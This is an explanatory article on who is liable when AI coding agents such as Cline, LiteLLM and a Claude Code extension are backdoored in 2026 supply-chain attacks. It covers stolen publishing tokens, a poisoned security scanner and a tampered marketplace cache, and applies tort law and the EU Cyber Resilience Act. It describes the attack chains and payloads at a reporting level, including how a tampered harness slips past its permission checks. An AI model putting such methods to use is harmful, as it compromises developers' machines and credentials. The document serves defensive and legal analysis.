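# Who is responsible when an AI agent is backdoored on its way to the user: liability, the Cyber Resilience Act and software bills of materials

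## How AI agents reach users, and what it means to be responsible

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and decide what to do next based on the results. Developers install coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the way they install most software, from online registries that store packages and extensions. During 2026 attackers used those registries to deliver copies with a backdoor, which is code that someone inserts to gain access to a machine or its data.

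Victims seldom catch the attackers, let alone collect money from them. The others who might be held responsible are the lab that develops the agent, the registry that serves it, the maintainer who publishes it and the user who installs it. Each can usually blame one of the others. Judging their claims requires some knowledge of how an agent gets onto a machine and a few legal terms.

### The harness

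Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness supplies file access, the ability to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), permission checks, and the loop that chains one action to the next. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) turned this loose usage into a test with four conditions. The system must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, rather than answer once and stop. It must also give the model tools, manage what enters the model's limited working memory, and include at least one control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

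The last condition matters most for backdoors, because the controls are part of the harness. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before it edits a file or runs a command. In automatic mode, a second model screens most actions. These checks guard against a model making mistakes or following hostile instructions, but they don't help much against a tampered copy of the harness, since the added code can run as soon as the program starts, without involving a model or prompting the user.

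That code can then do roughly what the user can do. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent can do in the terminal as "Any command you could run". The harness also needs a login or key for the model provider, and a developer's machine tends to hold cloud tokens, keys to remote servers and files full of passwords as well. The code's access is limited, though, because an ordinary user isn't an administrator. In October 2026 a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension tried to switch on remote login. According to the *Security notice* from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that step failed on most machines, partly because the code lacked administrator rights.

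An ordinary software library can also do much of this. An npm package can run a script at installation with the permissions of whoever installs it, so a compromised harness is worse only in degree. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an "amplified risk" from skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, because they run with broad system privileges. The paper doesn't measure the amplification, but there are decent reasons to think it is real. A library in a web application often runs on a server that holds little besides that application's secrets, and its developers can lock the version. A harness runs on the developer's own machine, alongside everything the developer works on. It normally starts programs and opens network connections, so malicious activity is harder for a security monitor to detect. Many harnesses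 also update themselves without asking.

### One release, from source to machine

Claude Code is a convenient release to follow because Anthropic documents its distribution in some detail. Programmers change the source code in a repository. A build then combines that source with third-party libraries into a file a computer can run, and many projects do this on rented machines. To put the file on a registry such as npm, the maintainer presents a publishing credential. This is often a token, a long string that the registry accepts as proof of identity, so anyone who has it can publish.

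The registry stores the release and serves it to anyone who requests it, often from a cache, a copy kept on a faster or nearer server. Anthropic distributes the same harness through its own installer, an npm package, the Homebrew and WinGet package managers, and signed repositories for three Linux package managers. Extensions for code editors go through separate marketplaces.

The last step can be automatic. A copy installed with Anthropic's own installer checks for a new version at startup and periodically while running, downloads it in the background and switches to it at the next start. By default it gets each release as soon as it appears. A user can choose a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind, or turn updates off, and an organisation can set a maximum version for all its staff. Copies installed through Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager must be upgraded manually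 unless the user sets up automatic upgrades.

Anthropic also publishes a list of checksums with each release and signs the list with its own key. A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing the file changes its checksum, but this reveals tampering only if someone compares the downloaded file's checksum with the published one. macOS and Windows builds carry signatures that the operating system's tools can verify. Linux builds aren't individually signed, so anyone who downloads one directly has to check it against the signed list. The list covers the program's binaries, while an editor extension from another company's marketplace is subject to whatever checks that marketplace applies.

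SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for tracing a package back to its source, lists threats to nearly every link in this chain. The table below pairs its examples with the party that controls each link.

| Step | Who controls it | Example from SLSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Maintainer, and whoever hosts the repository | Attackers broke into PHP's code server and added two malicious changes |
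| Build | Maintainer, and any company that supplies the build machines | An implant at SolarWinds added malicious code during each build |
| Publishing credential | Maintainer who holds it, registry that accepts it | An attacker with leaked credentials uploaded a malicious Codecov file |
| Registry and cache | Registry operator and its hosting suppliers | A researcher ran mirrors of popular registries that could have served malicious packages |
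| Choice of package | User or deployer | An attacker uploaded a package whose name resembled Browserify |
| Automatic update | Harness maker sets the default, user or deployer can change it | None |

Each library inside the harness has a path like this of its own.

One company can hold two of these positions. Anthropic is both a lab and the maintainer of Claude Code. Cursor makes a harness and runs the marketplace from which its users could install Claude Code. A commercial harness may depend on a library that one volunteer maintains. A deployer (an organisation that installs agents for its own work) has options that a lone user lacks, such as deciding which versions everyone in the organisation may run.

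All of them rely on suppliers the user has probably never heard of. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the October break-in at Cursor began with an access key that it had issued to Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company.

### Four ways in

In February 2026, an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to upload a release of the coding agent Cline in its maintainers' name, as GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records. The registry works as intended when it accepts such a release, because it can't tell a thief with a valid token from the owner. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how a package was built, can reveal that the file never went through the maintainer's usual build, if the installing software looks for one. Cline's maintainers began publishing with provenance after the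 attack.

An attacker who breaches a registry replaces the stored copy of the software without compromising the maker's systems or credentials. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reported that in October the attackers placed altered copies of the Claude Code extension on Cursor's cache under Anthropic's genuine identifier, while Microsoft's marketplace and the npm package stayed clean. A user who checked the publisher's name would have seen the correct one.

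A harness maker can, in good faith, publish a release that contains a dependency carrying malicious code, or that fetches one later. Agent frameworks depend on dozens of Python packages, as Wan et al. (2026) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) calls a dependency especially devious if it was trustworthy for many versions and turns malicious in a minor upgrade. Gateway libraries are particularly sensitive because they pass an application's requests to many AI providers. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing the AI Agent* that a compromised gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request.

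In a malicious listing, the attacker steals nothing but publishes their own package and waits for people, or their agents, to install it. Bhardwaj cites a count by the firm Koi Security, which found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in early 2026. That is about 12%, and 335 of them came from a single campaign. The marketplace required no review or signature before publication. A wider scan, which Bhardwaj also cites, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 on several platforms, fewer than two in a thousand, so the OpenClaw figure is a poor guide to skills in general. Still, a single malicious skill can reach every agent that installs community skills automatically. Wan et al. add that checksums don't help here, because a skill can do damage through plain-language instructions, and a checksum only confirms that nobody has altered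 them since publication. Provenance checks have the same limit, since a package built exactly as its malicious author intended passes them.

The categories can overlap. JFrog's *From Shai-Hulud to LiteLLM* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells a rival gateway, describes an npm package that connected agents to an email service and was copied from a legitimate project. It worked properly for fifteen versions, but the next one began forwarding every email to the attacker. To someone who installed an early version, this malicious listing would have looked like a trusted dependency that was later compromised. The same post traces the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a popular gateway library, to a security scanner in its build that leaked the publishing token. LiteLLM's maintainers had a credential stolen, while people whose agents pulled in LiteLLM through a plugin received a poisoned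 dependency, and each group could blame someone further up the chain.

The three tampered releases were available for hours, LiteLLM's for about three, Cline's for about eight and the Claude Code extension's for about eleven. A harness that updates itself could download one before anyone noticed. Waiting a week before installing updates would have avoided all three, but it would also have delayed security fixes by a week.

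### What the law means by responsible

People who run these services often speak of shared responsibility. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), from the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the Open VSX extension registry, calls on publishers to guard their tokens and on registries to improve detection and response. That division of work is sensible, but it doesn't settle who pays when somebody fails to do their share. The legal terms address that question.

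Regulation, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, sets duties in advance, and a public authority enforces them whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. A regulator might fine a harness maker for having no process for handling security flaws, even if no attacker had ever exploited one. Compensation comes after harm, when a court orders someone to pay the victim. A regulator's fine goes to the state and the victim may receive none of it, but proof that a company broke a safety rule can help the victim's own lawsuit.

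When a user has accepted a company's terms, that contract usually governs first in a dispute between them. The terms often contain a disclaimer, a clause that excludes or limits what the company owes. If they cap liability at a year's fees of $2,400, a firm that loses $300,000 to a backdoor might recover only $2,400. Common open-source licences go further, providing the code "as is" and excluding all liability. Consumer law overrides some disclaimers, particularly in Europe. A contract also generally binds only the parties to it, so a lab's terms don't automatically protect a registry.

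If no contract settles who is liable, a victim can sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, usually for negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the loss. A maintainer who leaves a publishing token in a public build log has probably been careless, while one whose token leaks through a reputable security scanner has a better defence. Defendants will also argue that the criminal, not they, caused the loss. Courts tend to be unsympathetic to this argument when the lapse was careless because it risked that very crime, as leaving a token unguarded risks theft.

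Under strict liability, a maker can be liable even if its security was excellent. If a backdoored harness wipes a user's files, the user could recover damages from the maker, provided a court accepts that the harness is a product and that the backdoored copy was defective. Both points are contested for software. Traditionally, the maker is liable only for defects that existed when the product left its control. An implant in the maker's own build meets that condition, but a copy swapped in on another company's cache probably doesn't.

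US courts also often refuse tort damages for purely financial harm, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, under what is called the economic loss rule. A company that spends $200,000 on replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding laptops may have its negligence suit dismissed and be left with only its contract, which contains the disclaimer. Exceptions vary by state. Since victims of a backdoor mostly lose money and staff time, courts could dismiss many of these cases under the rule before considering who was careless.

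Several parties may contribute to one loss that can't sensibly be divided among them. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party may then pursue the others for their shares. If a court holds a registry and its supplier jointly liable for $1 million and the supplier is bankrupt, the registry pays the full million. Many US states have limited this rule so that, at least in some cases, each defendant owes only its own share. The victim then bears whatever the bankrupt supplier can't pay.

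## Three compromises of 2026 and who controlled what failed

Before a court can divide a loss between several parties, it has to establish which of them controlled what failed. The public record is detailed enough to work that out for three compromises in 2026: Cline in February, LiteLLM in March (and again in October), and the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace at the end of October. The companies involved wrote most of that record, knowing that customers might sue. Their admissions are therefore more reliable than their defences, and timings from registries and outside researchers help check both.

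### Cline, 17 February

Cline is an open-source coding agent, and the attack hit the command-line version that developers install from npm. At 11:26 UTC (3:26 a.m. Pacific), someone used the stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0. According to GitHub's security advisory, the attacker left the program identical to the previous release and added one installation script. The script installed the legitimate agent OpenClaw without asking the user.

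StepSecurity, a company that monitors package releases, flagged the new version at 11:40, fourteen minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that 2.3.0 stood out because an ordinary user account had published it without a provenance attestation, whereas GitHub's automated build service had published Cline's earlier releases with one. npm accepted the release anyway, and it remained the current version for about eight hours. The maintainers released a clean 2.4.0 at 19:23 UTC and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. Deprecation attaches a warning to a package but doesn't delete it. By then there had been about 4,000 downloads. Some were probably automated builds or repeat installations, so the number of people affected is likely smaller.

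The advisory lists publishing with provenance among the changes the maintainers made after the attack, but Likhith quotes registry data in which Cline's releases already came through the automated, attested route. This difference matters for fault. If the registry data are right, which seems likely, the maintainers had already moved to a safer way of publishing but left an old token that still worked. In that case, revoking the token was the fix that mattered, because the safer route couldn't protect anyone while npm still accepted releases published with the old token.

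It's debatable how much harm this did. The advisory's severity rating is "low", presumably because OpenClaw isn't malicious. Likhith considers the incident much more serious, since OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with broad access to the machine and keeps running after the user removes Cline. Likhith also points to a critical flaw that could let an outsider take control of OpenClaw. But the flaw only affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the script fetched the latest version in mid-February, so most victims probably got a copy without it. Neither the advisory nor Likhith reports that the attacker used any of the installed copies. On this evidence, the victims lost some time checking and cleaning their machines, and few of them would sue over that.

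Neither account blames anyone except the thief. Likhith thanks the maintainers for a swift response. Eight hours is not especially swift, but they may well have been asleep for the first half of that window.

### LiteLLM, 24 March

The LiteLLM compromise had two stages. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the start to 19 March, when attackers broke into the project behind Trivy, an open-source security scanner. They moved the labels that mark Trivy's versions, so that builds set to use a trusted version received a malicious one. The malicious Trivy collected credentials from the builds that ran it. LiteLLM's build was one of them, and the stolen credentials included its token for publishing to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

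On 24 March the attackers used the token to bypass LiteLLM's normal build and upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, then 1.82.8 soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code took login keys for remote servers, cloud credentials, database passwords and any secrets in the machine's environment settings. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

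There is less agreement about how long the two versions were available:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI download data | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reported Hnyk's estimate the day after the attack. PyPI published its own figures nine days after the attack in its *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI's figures are the better ones to use because PyPI operates the registry and carried out the quarantine that stopped further installations. They also break the time down into 79 minutes from the upload to the first report and another 72 from that report to the quarantine. Hnyk's estimate works out at about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 800, so the totals differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time.

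A company that relied on LiteLLM's 40-minute figure would have cleared any machine that installed the package after about 11:20 UTC, but PyPI served the malicious versions until about 13:10. LiteLLM was more cautious in its instructions, warning anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC. By then, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

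Many of the victims had never chosen LiteLLM but had installed another package that depended on it. Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the software and everything it needs, was unaffected because it fixed the exact version of each component. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also unaffected.

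People found the attack quickly partly because the attackers made a mistake. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, and it started Python itself, so it kept triggering itself. According to Snyk, a user named McMahon saw a computer run out of memory, traced the problem to the newly installed package and published the findings, which spread to developer forums within an hour. PyPI received 13 reports in all.

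LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant security team and paused all releases. On 30 March it published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline. According to PyPI, the project also adopted Trusted Publishers, which has the registry issue a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

LiteLLM and PyPI both trace the attack to Trivy. That is partly fair, because Trivy's maintainers controlled the labels and LiteLLM had done nothing unusual by running a well-known scanner. But LiteLLM controlled what the scanner could read. A scanner doesn't need a token that can publish releases, and the new pipeline's "isolated environments" suggest that the old one hadn't kept the two apart. PyPI also advises maintainers to identify build tools by a fixed fingerprint, because anyone who controls a project can move its labels. LiteLLM might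 have escaped the attack if it had followed that advice.

The attackers themselves may yet be held responsible, at least in criminal court. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that investigators later linked the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two men as alleged members. Some of the losses have also led to lawsuits between victims and companies in the supply chain.

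### LiteLLM again, 21 October

LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline published malware seven months later, this time without anyone outside the company failing first. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own failure, and most of what it reports counts against the company.

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform that ran AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted one belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker took that token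 and used it to collect two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM had relaxed a safeguard that might have stopped the attack. Normally one engineer starts a release and a special account, which works only from a physical device in the office, approves it. That week, to speed up bug fixes, LiteLLM let any two engineers start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. After failing to get a change approved in the repository that controls releases, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and pointed the release process at malicious code. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

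Jensen and Wang argue that the relaxed rule probably made no difference, because an attacker with the owner's token could have changed the rule anyway. The attacker could have done so, but the change would have left at least one more conspicuous entry in the logs, which LiteLLM might have noticed. Jensen and Wang themselves believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid leaving such entries.

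Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI and as container images at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up for almost another hour while the company woke the people who had access to that registry. The container users who had escaped in March were exposed this time, but customers on the private enterprise release weren't.

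Martin cites the security firm Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

The October attack also shows the limits of the check that exposed the Cline release. That release had no attestation, but LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature would have passed verification. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with a method that doesn't need one. This makes key theft harder but would not, on its own, stop an attacker who controls the signing pipeline.

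### The Claude Code extension, 29 October

Eight days later, on 29 October, Cursor's marketplace served a tampered copy of version 2.1.313 of the Claude Code extension between about 2:27 a.m. and 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor named only that version in its first notice and later added 2.1.312. It says at most 5,000 people could have received either version. That is an upper limit on users, so it isn't comparable with the download counts for Cline and LiteLLM.

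The early reports located the tampered copy on Cursor's marketplace, but they also made this look like a failure at Anthropic. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, announced on 30 October that a backdoor had been found in the official extension, and added that version 2.1.313 had also been taken down from npm and the VS Code marketplace, where Anthropic itself publishes. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), published the same day, also used the word "official" in its headline. A reader who saw Anthropic's name, its genuine identifier and a plausible version number could easily have concluded that someone had taken over Anthropic's publishing account, as attackers had taken over publishing credentials at Cline and LiteLLM.

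A correction came quickly in Cursor's notice of 29 October, which stated that Anthropic hadn't developed the malicious version. The Hacker News noted in its article that investigators had since traced the problem to Cursor's marketplace. Rojas later reported Microsoft's statement that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised.

The best evidence is Cursor's account of 13 November. Cursor's marketplace gets extensions from Open VSX, so a tampered copy published through Anthropic's account should have appeared there too. Cursor found that Open VSX never had the malware. The attacker had instead written it directly into the cache from which Cursor serves extensions. Cursor had every reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Anthropic, which makes its account more credible.

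#### From a leaked key to the cache

Cursor's account of the cause begins, "It started at Fireworks." Fireworks exposed its access key for a storage area where Cursor shared records of coding sessions, and an attacker used the key to copy them. The records were mostly from 2025, and Cursor was permitted to use them for training models.

That key allowed only reading. The attacker needed several more steps to reach the marketplace, all of them through things that Cursor controlled. Cursor had removed most credentials from the session records before sharing them, but missed a few. The attacker used those to enter online services that Cursor's staff relied on, and found more data there, including archived source code and customer support messages. The data from Cursor's internal system included a credential that worked on the marketplace cache. If Cursor had removed every credential from the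 shared records, Fireworks' mistake would probably have exposed only session data.

Cursor more or less concedes this. It says the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate", and it apologised to those affected. Fireworks therefore bears some of the blame for the leak, but it's harder to hold it responsible for the backdoor, because a company in its position could hardly have foreseen that a key that couldn't change anything would lead to one.

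SpaceX owned Cursor by then. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, took effect on 14 August, and *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) confirmed it the next day. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude, so on the day of the attack a subsidiary of one lab was distributing another lab's harness. Ownership alone doesn't make SpaceX liable, since a parent company normally isn't responsible for what its subsidiary owes. But because the two labs compete, Cursor and Anthropic had little reason to protect each other when the public was deciding whom to blame.

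#### What it did to users

The tampered extension added the attacker's login key to the user's machine, installed programs that kept trying to connect to the attacker's server, and reported details of the computer, including the names but not the values of settings that looked like credentials. Uninstalling the extension left most of this in place, so each affected user had to clean the machine separately and replace any credentials on it. Anthropic had published version 2.1.314 by 30 October. An editor that updated automatically would have replaced the tampered extension with it, but the update wouldn't have removed what the extension had already installed.

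As with LiteLLM in March, the attackers' own mistakes limited the damage. Hall found that the Mac code was meant to check whether remote login was off and, if so, turn it on. Without administrator rights, the check was refused, and the code misinterpreted the refusal and skipped turning remote login on. The backdoor would still have worked on Macs where remote login was already on. The Windows code also had a fault.

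A separate group of people had data stolen earlier in the break-in. The attacker copied session records belonging to fewer than 0.05% of users who hadn't switched on Cursor's privacy setting, and the credentials of fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers. These people may never have installed the Claude Code extension. A claim by one of them would be about how Cursor and Fireworks handled data and would have little to do with the marketplace.

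Cursor cut off Fireworks' access, replaced the exposed credentials, rebuilt the marketplace and added scanning for secrets in its code and internal data. It told affected customers directly. This was separate from any report it owed to authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties had begun to apply in September. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

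### The failed controls

The table below lists controls that existed and failed, and leaves out precautions that nobody had taken, such as users waiting a few days before installing a new version. In every case, at least one failed control belonged to whoever published or served the tampered software. None belonged to Anthropic or to the people who installed the software.

| Case | Failed control | Who controlled it | Who bore the harm |
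|---|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0, 17 February | A publishing token, stolen and still able to publish outside the automated build | Cline's maintainers | Users, who had to remove an agent they hadn't asked for |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | The labels on Trivy's versions | Trivy's maintainers | LiteLLM, whose publishing token the attackers stole |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | Separation between the security scanner and the publishing token | LiteLLM | People and companies whose machines installed it, often as a dependency |
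| LiteLLM 1.107.0, 21 October | Revocation of a leaked key, limits on the agents' GitHub token, approval of releases | LiteLLM | People and companies who installed it, and LiteLLM, which had to replace its own credentials |
| Claude Code extension, 29 October | Secrecy of the key to Cursor's shared records | Fireworks | Cursor, and customers whose data was in those records |
| Claude Code extension, 29 October | Removal of credentials from shared records, and protection of the marketplace cache | Cursor | Up to 5,000 users, and Anthropic, whose name was on the tampered copies |

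## The view that the manufacturer should answer: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The companies behind Cline, LiteLLM and the Claude Code extension could have revoked a publishing token or locked down a build server, but the people who installed the software could not. This is the plainest argument for making whoever sells a product answer for its security. The seller picks the suppliers, decides who may publish a release and chooses whether installed copies update themselves.

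*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons". Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to supply it. Likewise, buyers can't tell from a download page whether a coding agent's maker guards its publishing token. A legal minimum binds every seller, so a careful company needn't lose customers to a careless and cheaper rival. Sellers also generally can't escape it through their terms of service, as they often can with customers' claims for losses.

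The weakness of this view is that the seller may have done nothing wrong, as seems true of Anthropic in October. EU law partly avoids this problem by requiring sellers to take precautions but not to guarantee the result.

### Which software counts as a product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. These products include baby monitors, smartwatches and apps, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

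The Act can cover a free product, but only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. Under Recital 15, software is commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties.) A lab that gives away its harness and charges for the model behind it fits that description. Open-source software that nobody makes money from gets much lighter treatment. A registry doesn't become a seller merely by hosting other people's packages.

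On 27 July 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance on where software ends and a service begins. It isn't binding, but regulators will probably follow it. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Act covers software that the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives and can run on their side. It generally doesn't cover software that runs on the maker's servers, such as a chatbot in a browser.

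Claude Code runs on the user's machine, so it is a product. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, but the Act probably covers that service too, because Article 3(2) includes remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Recital 11 gives the example of a phone app that needs its maker's programming interface. But if a developer connects another company's harness to the same model, the model is an outside supplier's cloud service and isn't part of that company's product. Whether the Act covers the same Anthropic server could therefore depend on which program sent the request.

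The guidance also says that a manufacturer's internal systems, such as build pipelines and the infrastructure that distributes security updates, don't count as remote processing. Attackers targeted such systems in 2026. The Act still reaches them indirectly, because the manufacturer has to take its risk assessment into account during production and delivery (Article 13(2)) and distribute updates securely. But under recital 11, the rules on remote processing don't extend to the security of a company's networks as a whole. The credentials that Cursor left in the records it shared with Fireworks probably fall under general company security, which the Act mostly doesn't regulate.

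### What a manufacturer must do

The first part of Annex I sets the security requirements for the product, which must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and with controls against unauthorised access. The product must also protect programs, commands and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised, and report any corruption. Most of these rules apply only where the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows they are relevant, and the overall standard is an "appropriate" level of security.

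The rule about unauthorised changes is most relevant to a backdoored extension. Cursor's editor installed a file that differed from the copy on Open VSX. It could have refused the file if it had compared the two fingerprints first. The Act doesn't specifically require that check, but a manufacturer that skips it after December 2027 may have to explain why its risk assessment didn't call for it.

The second part of the annex covers the period after release. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test regularly, publish details of the flaws they have fixed, give outsiders a way to report new ones and list the product's components in an SBOM. Point 7 requires them to distribute updates securely. LiteLLM had a publishing token that a security scanner could read and a master key that still worked four months after leaking. A commercial manufacturer would struggle to defend either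 lapse.

The Act requires manufacturers to turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, while letting users opt out or postpone them. This gets fixes to users quickly, but it would deliver a backdoored release just as quickly. Recital 56 exempts products whose users wouldn't expect automatic updates, including those meant for professional networks, and a maker of coding agents might rely on that. Manufacturers must also separate security updates from new features where this is technically feasible, so a cautious company could install fixes at once and wait a week for everything else. An attacker could still label a malicious release as a security fix, but users would have fewer releases to accept in a hurry.

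#### Components from other suppliers

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise "due diligence" when they build other people's components into a product, including open-source components that nobody sells. Recital 34 suggests checking whether the component carries the CE mark (the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), gets regular security updates and has vulnerabilities listed in public databases, or running extra security tests. One of these may be enough, depending on the risk.

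Recital 34's checks are better suited to finding neglected components than well-maintained ones that an attacker has just altered. Suppose a company had been about to ship a harness containing LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March. LiteLLM received frequent updates, and no database would have listed the malicious version in the first hour. The CE mark for software under this Act didn't exist yet. Only the extra tests might have caught the problem.

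The duty in Article 13(5) also seems to cover only what goes into the product. Trivy, the scanner that leaked LiteLLM's token, ran during the build and wasn't a component of LiteLLM. The article probably wouldn't have required LiteLLM to examine it, although a good risk assessment of the build would have included it.

According to Orrick, the guidance says that a manufacturer is responsible for the compliance of the finished product, including a component's effect on it, but not for the component's own compliance. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer, deal with the problem and share any fix it writes (Article 13(6)).

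#### Support and self-declaration

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and must tell buyers the month and year when support ends. A harness may have several releases a week, but its maker is generally allowed to patch only the latest version if users can move to it free of charge and without paying to change their equipment. A company that stays a few versions behind to avoid backdoors may therefore have to install the newest release to get a fix.

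Makers of most products can assess their own compliance, declare it and attach the CE mark. Stricter procedures apply to the "important" products in Annex III, such as browsers, password managers, operating systems and virtual assistants for smart homes. Coding agents aren't on the list, though a compromised one can read many of the secrets a password manager protects if the user has also left them in files. The Commission can add categories, normally with at least a year's notice before the stricter procedures apply.

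### Reporting an attack

Article 14 is the only part of the Act that already binds manufacturers. It has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. It also covers products that were on the market before that date, so it applied to Claude Code and Cursor's editor by the time of the October attack.

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting their products' security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against someone. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has let, or could let, malicious code into a product or a user's systems. A manufacturer must therefore report such an incident even if the attacker's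 code was faulty.

Recital 68 describes severe incidents as those affecting the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes in a way that increases the risk to users. Its example is an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel the manufacturer uses to release security updates. This closely matches the October LiteLLM incident, in which LiteLLM's own pipeline published the malicious version, although the lighter rules for open-source software complicate that case.

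The manufacturer reports through a single online platform to a national cyber incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The team is normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its security decisions. A manufacturer with no base in the EU finds its team using an ordered list of criteria, which starts with the country of its authorised representative and ends with the country where most of its users are.

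The reporting deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. The Commission's guidance ties this to existing EU rules on reporting data breaches and network incidents, under which an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has happened. It can investigate briefly first, but it can't wait for a full explanation. The last column of the table applies the deadlines to Cursor, assuming the company became aware no later than 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October, when it stopped serving the extension.

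| Report | Deadline | Contents | Due in the Cursor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, and the EU countries where it knows the product is available | 30 October |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Nature of the incident, first assessment, steps taken and steps users can take | 1 November |
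| Final report | One month after the incident notification | Severity, impact, likely cause and remedies | About 1 December |

For an exploited vulnerability, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, what happened and how to protect themselves. If a manufacturer is slow to do this, the response team can warn users itself. The team can also inform the public or require the manufacturer to do so. To encourage openness, Article 17(4) ensures that reporting alone doesn't increase a company's liability.

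These deadlines are too long to stop attacks like those of 2026. Every tampered release whose period of availability is known was gone within about eleven hours, well before an early warning would have been due. Warnings can still limit further damage. Five days passed between the attack on Trivy and the first malicious LiteLLM release, long enough for a project that knew it had run the compromised scanner to replace its tokens.

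### Did Cursor or Anthropic have to report?

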